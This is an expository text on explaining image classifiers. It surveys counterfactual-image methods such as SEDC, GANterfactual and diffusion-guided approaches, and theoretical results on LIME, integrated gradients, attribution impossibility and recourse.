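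Many pixel changes that are too small to see can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that a two-class network is close to linear around one photograph, that brightness runs from 0 to 1, and that the weights average 0.01 in absolute size. Shifting every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction that increases the logit raises it by $150{,}528 \times 0.01 / 255 \approx 5.9$, enough to move a probability from 0.05 to 0.95.

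Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so most directions in pixel space lead away from the data manifold. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason a search that puts too much weight on similarity ends in an adversarial example. The training data do not constrain the classifier in directions that leave the manifold, and its output can change steeply there.

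Classifiers trained to withstand adversarial attacks are an exception. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) note in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that, for these classifiers, the same search tends to produce visible, meaningful changes. However, such training usually reduces accuracy, and it produces a different classifier from the one that needed explaining.

An adversarial example is faithful to the classifier, which responds to the change in the image. It fails as an explanation because a person cannot see or name that change. Requiring counterfactual images to be plausible makes the changes understandable, but can also exclude patterns the classifier relies on.

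### Removing superpixels

One way to avoid invisible changes is to allow only large ones. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, divide the image into superpixels, as LIME does, and look for a small set whose removal changes the class. The set should be irreducible, meaning that removing only part of it would leave the class unchanged.

The SEDC algorithm first removes each superpixel on its own. If no single removal changes the predicted class, it keeps the removal that lowered that class's score most and tries removing each of the other superpixels as well. It continues from whichever combination has lowered the score most so far, until one changes the class. A variant called SEDC-T searches for removals that change the prediction to a class the user chooses.

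In a photograph of a chihuahua divided into 37 superpixels, replacing two superpixels near the nose with the image's mean colour changed the classifier's prediction to "French bulldog". A search that ends with two superpixels needs at least 37 + 36 = 73 runs of the classifier, compared with LIME's default of 1,000.

The set of superpixels SEDC returns differs from a ranking by importance. In a test on 100 photographs of cats, Vermeire and Martens removed as many of LIME's top superpixels as SEDC had needed to change the class, and the class changed in only 48.7 per cent of cases. The bicycle example shows why. LIME gave identical heatmaps for three classifiers: one that needs both wheels, one in which each wheel adds 0.45 to the score, and one that needs only one wheel. SEDC returns one wheel for the first two, because hiding one wheel takes the score below 0.5 in both, and two wheels for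 the third. Its output therefore distinguishes the third classifier from the others, but not the first two from each other.

For the third classifier, the search can remove more superpixels than necessary. No single removal lowers the score, so the algorithm may pick the frame first and end up removing all three. Checking every subset of the three afterwards would drop the frame. Vermeire and Martens made this check on the cat photographs and found a smaller set in 2 of 100 cases. In 2 others, with sets of 16 and 23 superpixels, there were too many subsets to check within 15 seconds.

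Removing parts of an image can only take evidence away, so it may not be enough to make a classifier predict the correct class. When Vermeire and Martens applied SEDC-T to 2,121 misclassified photographs, it reached the correct class within 15 seconds in 86 per cent of cases. Many of the failures were photographs of a computer mouse on a desk that the classifier had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". In one of these, the classifier still did not predict "mouse" after the algorithm had removed everything except the mouse.

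The fill value matters, as it does for LIME. After SEDC blurred the name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck in a portrait, the predicted class changed from "military uniform" to "mask". Either the missing details or the blur itself may have caused this. Jeanneret and colleagues point out more generally that unrealistic artefacts leave the cause of a changed decision unclear.

### Swapping regions with another image

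Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take the replacement from a real image of the target class, which they call the distractor. They split the network into a first part $h$, which turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, and a second part, which turns the grid into class scores. The edit copies cells from the distractor's grid into the original's:

$$h(I^*) = (1 - a)\circ h(I) + a \circ P\,h(I')$$

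The original image is $I$ and the distractor is $I'$. The vector $a$ contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The permutation $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells so that, for example, a beak on the left can replace a beak on the right. The symbol $\circ$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. The aim is to change the predicted class by replacing as few cells as possible.

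Trying every combination of swaps would take too long, so the method makes the best single swap, then the next best, until the class changes. With a 16 × 16 grid, there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible swaps at the first step. A faster version lets $a$ and $P$ take fractional values and improves them by gradient descent. On photographs of birds, this version found the same swap as the full search in about 80 per cent of cases.

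In one example, the network classified a bird as a crested auklet, and the user wanted to know why it was not classified as a red-faced cormorant. The method put a box around the beak in an image of each bird. It outputs these boxes rather than an edited photograph because it swaps features inside the network. Goyal and colleagues consider the explanation faithful by design, since it uses the classifier's own features. Although both sets of features come from real images, the mixture may not match any real image, so the second half of the network may receive a combination that did not occur in training. The explanation also depends on the distractor, here the cormorant image, and a different cormorant could change where the box is placed.

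### Filling regions with generated content

A generative model is a network trained to produce images that resemble its training data, and it can stand in for the data manifold. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) used one to solve the fill-value problem in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of being kept. It repeatedly draws a mask from these probabilities, fills the gaps with the generative model to match the surroundings, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. The whole process takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor.

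FIDO can look for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the class score, or for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced. Chang and colleagues found more artefacts with the first version. They suspect that lowering the score is too easy because any change that favours one of the other 999 classes will do, which also makes adversarial examples easy to find. They therefore used the second version for the rest of their experiments.

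Despite the paper's title, the method outputs a saliency map, in the loose sense that includes occlusion. The map shows the probability for each pixel, and the filled-in images are used only to compute it.

### Translating one class into another

Generators can also alter the whole image, and Cao and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. The first uses a ready-made generator $g$, which turns a short code into an image, and searches for a code whose image the classifier puts in the target class. The second trains a generator on the classifier's outputs. This generator produces a counterfactual in a single pass but must be retrained for every new classifier. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2020) takes the second approach.

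Counterfactual images can be generated with methods based on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. A CycleGAN uses two such pairs to translate between two sets of images. One generator, $G$, turns images of class $X$ into images of class $Y$, and the other, $F$, does the reverse. Training does not require pairs of matching images, such as X-rays of the same person with and without pneumonia.

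GANterfactual adds the classifier to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}}(G) + L_{\text{GAN}}(F) + 10\,L_{\text{cycle}} + L_{\text{identity}} + L_{\text{counter}}$$

- $L_{\text{GAN}}(G) = \mathbb{E}_y[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D_Y(G(x)))]$, where $D_Y$ is the discriminator for class $Y$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images of a class. The discriminator's training raises this term and the generator's lowers it. $L_{\text{GAN}}(F)$ does the same for class $X$.
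- $L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_x\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$ penalises differences between an image and its translation there and back.
- $L_{\text{identity}} = \mathbb{E}_y\|G(y) - y\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_x\|F(x) - x\|_1$ penalises changes to images that already belong to the target class.
- $L_{\text{counter}} = \mathbb{E}_x\|C_2(G(x)) - (0,1)\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}_y\|C_2(F(y)) - (1,0)\|_2^2$, where $C_2$ gives the classifier's two probabilities, penalises translations that the classifier does not put in the target class.

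The last term still penalizes a translation after the classifier's decision has changed. At a probability of 0.51 for the target class, the penalty is $0.49^2 + 0.49^2 = 0.48$, compared with 0.005 at 0.95. Mertes and colleagues chose a target probability of 1 because they wanted changes that people without medical training could see. They mention (0.49, 0.51) as an alternative that would stay closer to the decision boundary. Their images therefore do not show the smallest changes that alter the decision.

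The method was tested on a network that classified chest X-rays as healthy or showing pneumonia with 91.7 per cent accuracy. The baseline was an ordinary CycleGAN, trained without $L_{\text{counter}}$. The table gives the flip rate, the share of attempted counterfactual images that change the classifier's decision.

| Label of the test image | Images | Ordinary CycleGAN | GANterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
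| Healthy | 1,770 | 34.58% | 99.77% |
| Pneumonia | 1,202 | 42.43% | 87.19% |
| All | 2,972 | 37.75% | 94.68% |

Translating an image between classes is a different task from explaining a classifier. An ordinary CycleGAN is trained without the classifier and learns how healthy and diseased X-rays differ in the training data. According to Mertes and colleagues, the two tasks can give different results because a classifier may ignore some of the features that distinguish the classes, and because it makes mistakes.

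Only 37.75 per cent of the translations changed the classifier's decision, and the classifier's errors alone cannot explain such a low rate. If the translations had been as good as real X-rays of the other class, and the classifier's errors on originals and translations had been independent, about 85 per cent would have changed the decision. Most translations must have lacked the features this classifier uses. The discriminators may have relied on other features, or the CycleGAN may have changed the images too little.

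GANterfactual's higher flip rate does not prove that its images show what the classifier uses. Suppose pneumonia affects two features of an X-ray and the classifier uses only one. The discriminator rewards the generator for changing both, and the cycle term does not penalize this as long as the second generator can change them back. A faint pattern that flips the classifier's prediction would also count as a success if the discriminator did not detect it. Mertes and colleagues inspected the images and found that the lungs kept their main structure but changed in opacity, the feature that distinguishes the two classes in this dataset.

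### A network that is its own generator

An invertible neural network needs no separate generator, because every feature vector corresponds to exactly one image, which the network can compute. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues trained one to distinguish two kinds of artificial animal built from blocks. It was 96.7 per cent accurate.

The network $\varphi$ turns an image $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$, and a linear classifier computes the logit $w \cdot z + b$. To raise the logit, move the features along the weight vector $w$ by a step of size $\alpha$ and turn the result back into an image:

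$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The new logit is

$$w \cdot (z + \alpha w) + b = (w \cdot z + b) + \alpha\,(w \cdot w)$$

so the change is exactly $\alpha\,(w \cdot w)$. Suppose the original logit is −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18, and $w \cdot w = 0.5$. A step of $\alpha = 3$ brings the logit to 0, where the decision changes. A step of $\alpha = 4$ brings it to $-1.5 + 4 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, a probability of 0.62.

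Moving along $w$ also raises the logit with the smallest change to the features. Any change that raises the logit by 2 has a length of at least $2/\sqrt{0.5} \approx 2.83$, and the step with $\alpha = 4$ has exactly this length. The formula therefore solves the search problem directly when distance is measured between feature vectors. It may not give the smallest visible change, because equal steps in the features can look very different in the image.

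Feeding $\tilde{x}$ back into the network returns $z + \alpha w$, apart from any rounding or clipping of pixel values, so the decision is bound to change. The method generates the image without a second network. The formula does not guarantee that $\tilde{x}$ is realistic, since $\varphi^{-1}$ produces an image for any feature vector, including those far from all the training data. Sixt and colleagues trained the network with an unsupervised objective as well as on the class labels. The method requires the classifier itself to be invertible, so it cannot explain an ordinary network already in use.

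### Guiding a diffusion model

For ordinary classifiers, most recent methods use a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise. Training images receive increasing amounts of random noise $\epsilon$, so that after $t$ steps an image $x_0$ has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The network learns to reverse this process one step at a time. Starting from a partly noisy version of a photograph, it produces a realistic image with roughly the same layout.

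According to *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), DiME was the first method to use guided diffusion for counterfactuals. It adds noise to the original image up to step 60 of 200 and then removes it again. At each denoising step, it shifts the image in the direction that lowers a loss with terms for the classifier's probability of the target class, similarity of appearance, and pixel-by-pixel distance from the original. The classifier needs a clean image, so DiME runs the denoising to the end from every intermediate step. This takes roughly 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps, compared with 60 for an unguided run.

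ACE, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, starts from an adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model as a filter:

1. Add a little noise to the image, 5 steps out of 50 for small photographs of faces, and remove it with the diffusion model.
2. Run the classifier on the filtered image and compute the loss for the target class, plus a penalty on distance from the original.
3. Trace the gradient back through the filter, adjust the unfiltered image and repeat, 50 times in all.
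4. Mark the areas where the result differs most from the original. Regenerate the image inside them and restore the original everywhere else.

The filter removes the fine noise that attacks normally rely on, so the optimiser has to find a change that survives filtering. The last step is necessary because the diffusion model also introduces unrelated changes. In photographs of faces, for example, it could alter the hairstyle when the goal was to change the smile.

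Guo and colleagues shortened DiME's procedure by estimating the clean image in a single calculation at each step, and their method runs more than 30 times faster. To prevent scattered changes, it uses a mask that allows edits only where the classifier's gradient is largest, in the top 5 per cent of pixels for smiles and the top 10 per cent for most other tasks. A second, smaller mask limits the changes made to the clean image, and the method recomputes both masks as the image changes.

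These masks are essentially the plain gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues, so the method builds in much of the agreement between its edits and the classifier's saliency map. Guo and colleagues present this agreement as an advantage, but it is not independent evidence that either explanation is right. Like the gradient, the method may also miss features whose effect has levelled off, because the mask can leave them out.

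### Flow matching and edited embeddings

LeapFactual, the method of Cao and colleagues, needs no gradients from the classifier. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to output a velocity for every point and time, so that following the velocities turns random noise into the codes of realistic images. The velocity also depends on the class that the classifier assigned to each training image. To edit an image, the method follows the flow backwards under the current class, which removes information about that class, and then forwards under the target class. It does this in many small steps and checks the classifier's prediction after each.

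LeapFactual needs only labels, so it could in principle explain a human annotator's judgments. Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to simulate an annotator sorting faces into smiling and not smiling. Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 20 raised the share of images that reached the target class from 70.6 to 99.3 per cent. It also moved the images further from the originals, increasing the perceptual distance from 0.149 to 0.180.

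An optional second stage continues past the classifier's decision boundary to try to reach the true boundary between the classes. Cao and colleagues call the resulting images "reliable" counterfactuals and tested them as additional training data for a galaxy classifier with an accuracy of 81.1 per cent. Adding all the ordinary counterfactuals lowered accuracy to 79.7 per cent, while adding all the reliable ones raised it to 82.4 per cent. Ordinary counterfactuals stop at the boundary of a classifier that is often wrong, so many of them presumably do not belong to the class they are supposed to show. This makes them poor training data but useful for finding where the classifier goes wrong. Second-stage images are more typical of the target class but give less information about what was enough to change the decision.

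Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, edit the embedding of the image, the list of numbers by which a large pretrained model such as CLIP represents it. A diffusion model then turns the edited embedding back into an image. Before editing, they fit a linear classifier $w \cdot z$ that imitates the original classifier on these embeddings. For a chosen direction $v_k$, such as one that represents hair colour, the change is

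$$\delta = \frac{-2\,w \cdot z}{w \cdot v_k}\,v_k$$

which turns the linear classifier's score from $w \cdot z$ into $-w \cdot z$. As with the invertible network, a formula replaces the search, and each direction gives a separate counterfactual. However, the guarantee applies only to the linear imitation, in the same way that LIME's weights describe its surrogate. The original classifier might not change its decision when it receives the generated image.

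### How much of the edit comes from the generator

A counterfactual image depends on both the classifier and the generator, so the flip rate can change greatly while the classifier stays the same. Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME with its default settings on a set of high-resolution faces and obtained a flip rate of 41 per cent. When they increased one scaling factor in DiME's loss, the flip rate rose to 97 per cent. A low flip rate may therefore mean only that the guidance was too weak.

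A flip rate can also be high partly because it counts adversarial examples that the generator failed to remove. Bender and Morik count a flip only if a second network agrees with it. They train this network from scratch to imitate the classifier, so it should share the classifier's strategy but not the accidental weaknesses of its weights. They compared several methods on artificial pictures, including FastDiME, a faster version of DiME, and Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which is designed to produce several different counterfactuals. The task was to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background also matched the class in 98 per cent of the training images.

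| Method | Flips confirmed by the second network | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0% | 0.02 |
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.02 |
| FastDiME | 6.5% | 2.95 |
| Smooth Counterfactual Explorer | 36.0% | 0.02 |
| Bender and Morik | 17.5% | 64.18 |

These scores are far below the success rate of at least 95 per cent that Jeanneret and colleagues report for ACE on photographs. However, the two measures differ, and a low score could mean either that an edit failed to change the classifier's decision or that it changed the decision without agreement from the second network. The pictures were also artificial, and the developers of one of the methods made the comparison. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an ordinary flip rate as proof of a meaningful change.

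Generators also learn which features occur together. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that many of these studies use, blond hair often occurs with heavy make-up and seldom with the label "male". Bender and Morik show an example in which an earlier method changes the eyebrows along with the hair. The classifier may use eyebrows, or the generator may have learned that light eyebrows go with blond hair, and we cannot tell which from the image alone.

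A generated counterfactual can change features that the classifier ignores. The bicycle classifier, for example, ignores the frame, but a generator may have learned from its training photographs that a missing wheel usually comes with a missing frame. Its counterfactual for "not a bicycle" then removes both, the score falls from 0.9 to 0, and a viewer wrongly concludes that the frame matters. Putting the frame back leaves the score at 0, and putting the wheel back returns it to 0.9. Real counterfactual images can be checked the same way, by undoing one part of the edit at a time and rerunning the classifier. This applies Vermeire and Martens's irreducibility test to generated changes, although a partly undone edit may no longer look realistic.

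The opposite error, in which the image leaves out a feature the classifier used, is harder to detect. A counterfactual image cannot show a feature that its generator cannot produce, and ACE's filter is designed to remove fine patterns. If a classifier relies on such a pattern, for example the noise of a particular scanner, the search has to change the decision in some other way. The resulting image may be realistic, close to the original and successful in changing the class, but still not show the feature that led to the original decision.

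## What mathematical results say about the three kinds of explanation

A theorem about an explanation method holds for every case that meets its assumptions, not only for the classifiers and images tested in an experiment. Four papers from 2021 and 2022 prove results about what LIME converges to, how it relates to gradient methods, and what attributions and counterfactuals can guarantee. In these theorems, a counterfactual is a nearby input with a different decision, whether or not it looks realistic.

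### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same image give different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that the coefficients settle down as the number of samples grows. They assume that the classifier's output cannot exceed some bound $M$, which is true of any probability, that a fair coin decides whether to hide each superpixel, and that the regression has no ridge penalty. For a given image, segmentation, fill value and kernel width, there is then a fixed list of coefficients $w^*$ that LIME approaches. The fitted coefficients $\hat w$ lie within $\epsilon$ of $w^*$ with probability at least $1 - \eta$ if the number of samples $n$ satisfies

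$$n \gtrsim \max(M, M^2)\,\frac{d^7}{\epsilon^2}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The formula leaves out a numerical constant.

The proof starts from the standard least-squares solution, $\hat w = \hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Gamma$. The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ depends only on the masks and their sample weights, while $\hat\Gamma$ also depends on the classifier's outputs. Both are averages over independent samples, so they approach their expected values as the number of samples grows. All superpixels have the same chance of being visible, so the expected value of $\hat\Sigma$ has only three distinct entries, and Garreau and Mardaoui could invert it by hand.

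The bound is far too large to help in choosing a sample size. At LIME's default width of 0.25, the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, while the default number of samples is 1,000. The bound gives a number of samples that is enough, but fewer may also be enough. When Garreau and Mardaoui tested simple functions on handwritten digits, the coefficients from five runs with 1,000 samples each were close to the predicted limits.

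Convergence does not make an explanation faithful: the surrogate for the toy bicycle classifier was wrong even with every possible mask.

The limit has a simple form when the kernel is very wide:

$$w^*_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

This is the same difference between the average scores with and without the superpixel that gave each bicycle wheel 0.45. Garreau and Mardaoui applied the theory to a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. With black fill, a detected shape that lies inside one superpixel gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 1/2 for two superpixels and 1/4 for three. The coefficient halves even if only a small corner of the shape crosses into a second superpixel.

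For a linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$, the result holds at every kernel width:

$$w^*_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - b_u)$$

Here $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$, and $b_u$ is the fill value at pixel $u$. Hiding the superpixel lowers the score by exactly this amount, regardless of which other superpixels are visible, so the surrogate fits perfectly.

The formula also shows that LIME's default mean-colour fill can completely hide a region's effect. Suppose a superpixel consists of two pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.6, and the classifier adds their brightness with a weight of 1 each. With black fill, the coefficient is 0.8. With mean fill, it is $(0.2 - 0.4) + (0.6 - 0.4) = 0$, because the deviations from the mean cancel out. LIME's default explanation would therefore not show the effect of a region on a classifier that relies only on the region's average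 brightness.

### How close LIME is to integrated gradients

A deep network is not linear, but the formula for linear classifiers suggests an approximation. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced each weight $\lambda_u$ with the average gradient on the straight line between the fill image $b$ and the original image $x$:

$$w_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} (x_u - b_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

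The right-hand side is the sum of integrated gradients over the superpixel, with the fill image as the baseline. The two sides are equal for linear classifiers. No theorem covers other classifiers, so Garreau and Mardaoui measured the agreement on 1,000 images per network. They listed the five superpixels with the largest coefficients under each method, then divided the number in both lists by the number in at least one.

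| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ILSVRC photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ILSVRC photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ILSVRC photographs | 0.35 |

Choosing five superpixels at random would give an overlap of about 0.05. An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists typically share two or three of their five superpixels, so neither method can replace the other for large networks.

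Integrated gradients and LIME give different values when several superpixels interact. If the bicycle classifier needed the frame as well as both wheels, integrated gradients would give each superpixel 0.3, while LIME with equal weights would give 0.225. The values differ because integrated gradients fades in the whole image at once, whereas LIME hides a random half of the superpixels. The link between the two methods disappears for a random forest, because its output changes only in steps. The gradient is zero between steps, so the integrated gradients are also zero, but LIME's coefficients can be nonzero.

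*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derived LIME's limit for a small text classifier built on attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to the words in a text. LIME's explanations differed clearly from gradient-based ones for this classifier too.

### Eight methods as approximations of the classifier

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed more generally how LIME and gradient methods are related. Eight common attributions turn out to be solutions of the same kind of problem:

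$$g^* = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\,\ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

The random quantity $\xi$ alters the image $x$, and its distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the simple model $g$ is from the classifier $f$ on the altered copy. LIME's objective has roughly this form. To include gradient methods, Han and colleagues used a loss they call gradient matching, which compares the slopes of $g$ and $f$ instead of their scores.

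| Method | Altered copies of the image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Random noise added, with its size shrinking to 0 | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | Random noise added | Squared error |
| Integrated gradients | Whole image faded by a random amount | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | Whole image faded very slightly | Gradient matching |
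| LIME | Random masks with LIME's weights | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Squared error |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to the image instead of hiding superpixels. The proof for the gradient methods uses the fact that a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the slope that best matches the classifier's varying gradients, in squared error, is their average. Averaging over noisy copies of the image gives SmoothGrad. Averaging over faded copies and multiplying by the pixel values gives integrated gradients with a black baseline. Grad-CAM does not fit the framework, and counterfactual images are outside it because they do not approximate the classifier with a simpler model.

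From this common form, Han and colleagues derived what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\max_x \ell(f, g, x)$$

be the smallest worst-case error that any allowed surrogate can achieve over all inputs. Suppose an explanation has an error of at most $\epsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood. According to the theorem, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $d(f, G)$. The proof follows from the definition: every surrogate must be wrong by at least $d(f, G)$ at some input, and any neighbourhood that contains this input will do.

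For the bicycle classifier, this unavoidable error is 0.225. Every linear surrogate satisfies $g(1,1) - g(1,0) - g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 0$, where the inputs record which wheels are visible. The same sum for the classifier is 0.9, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 0.9. LIME with equal weights spreads this total evenly, giving an error of 0.225 in each case. A surrogate with occlusion's values, $-0.9 + 0.9z_1 + 0.9z_2$, is exact when at most one wheel is hidden but off by 0.9 when both are. Occlusion is therefore better for showing what happens when a single wheel is hidden.

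Under the theorem, some explanations can still be better than others. Once the user has chosen a neighbourhood and a loss, the best explanation is the one that minimises the loss there. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may also be far from the original image and contain only unrealistic inputs. If the classifier is linear and $G$ contains all linear models, $d(f, G)$ is 0 and the theorem is trivial.

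Han and colleagues test the methods on this linear case because, they argue, an explanation should recover a model that is already simple. For $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights $w$. The other five return each weight multiplied by its pixel value. Methods that only switch features on and off can miss non-linear effects entirely. For example, if a pixel has brightness $x = 0.5$ and the score is $\sin(2\pi x)$, hiding the pixel by setting its brightness to 0 leaves the score at 0, but darkening it to 0.25 raises the score to 1.

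Their experiments used tabular data rather than images. They took a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features and altered the features that each method ranked as unimportant. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the test replaced values with zero, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise. So the outcome of a faithfulness test can depend on whether it alters inputs the same way as the method it tests.

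### When an attribution cannot reveal the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for a large group of methods, using attributions to predict how a change to the image would affect the score can be no better than guessing. People often read attributions this way, taking a positive value on a patch to suggest that strengthening the patch would raise the score, and a value of zero to suggest that changing it would do nothing.

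Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the output from the baseline, or from the average over several baselines. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

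A further assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that interests the user, as a black image normally does. Another is that the set of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with piecewise linear behaviour further away. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition.

Suppose the user wants to know whether the score falls or rises when feature $j$ increases slightly. The user looks at the attribution and applies some rule to decide. Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "falls", and sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "rises", each taken for the least favourable classifier. The theorem states that, for every possible rule,

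$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

A single pixel illustrates the proof. Its brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is black. One classifier has the score $f(x) = x$. Another's score rises from 0 to 0.6 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then falls by 0.1 for every further 0.1 of brightness. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the actual pixel, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 for both. Brightening the pixel to 0.6 raises the first score to 0.6 but lowers the second to 0.4. Because the attributions are identical, no rule based on them can distinguish the two classifiers.

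When there are many features, Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to handle them one at a time. They can combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with any attribution value by choosing the slope outside it. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is broader than the theorem.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that integrated gradients usually misleads people about networks trained on real images. Training might favour networks for which the attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues partly addressed this with a simple family of functions, $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50 per cent of cases.

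They also ran experiments on networks trained to classify handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The task was to predict how the output would respond when a single pixel changed by up to 10 per cent of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing, but so did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tabular data, the last three sometimes did much better than guessing.

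The image experiments are weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it, because they tested a version that added random noise to pixels and had no superpixels. A single pixel also has little effect on most image classifiers, and few users would ask about one. The theorem, however, does extend to groups of features.

The plain gradient has a guarantee for one narrow task. If the change is small enough, the gradient reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while SHAP and integrated gradients can still fail because they depend on the distant baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the classifier on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the input, a property known as being $L$-Lipschitz. To find out whether the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when one feature changes by up to $\delta$,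 the user tries $n$ random changes. This test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs of the classifier give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90 per cent sensitivity for a watermark of 10 pixels.

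### Pointing to a different decision without jumping

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider an attribution $\varphi_f(x)$ as a direction in which to change the input. They ask for two properties:

- **Recourse sensitivity.** If some change within the user's reach would give a satisfactory outcome, the attribution must point towards one. In symbols, $\varphi_f(x) = \alpha(y - x)$ for some $\alpha > 0$ and some $y$ in $T(x)$, the set of satisfactory inputs within a distance $\delta$ of $x$.
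- **Continuity.** A very small change to the input must not make the attribution jump.

A counterfactual $x'$ counts as an attribution here, with $\varphi_f(x) = x' - x$.

The theorem applies to any measure of satisfaction that depends only on the classifier's outputs before and after the change. It excludes trivial cases, such as users who are always satisfied, and requires the input space to contain a line longer than $\delta$. Under these conditions, some continuous function $f$ has no attribution with both properties.

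A classifier with two decision boundaries shows why. Suppose it accepts a grey patch if the patch's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, and the user can change the brightness by up to 0.4. At 0.3, only darkening leads to acceptance, so the attribution must be negative. At 0.7, only brightening does, so it must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be 0 somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. But the user can get any patch in that range accepted, so the attribution can't be 0 there.

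The nearest counterfactual resolves the conflict by changing abruptly at a brightness of 0.5. At 0.49 the nearest accepted value is 0.2, a change of −0.29, and at 0.51 it is 0.8, a change of +0.29, so two almost identical patches receive opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues prove the general case by placing a function of the same shape, flat in the middle and different on both sides, along a line in the input space.

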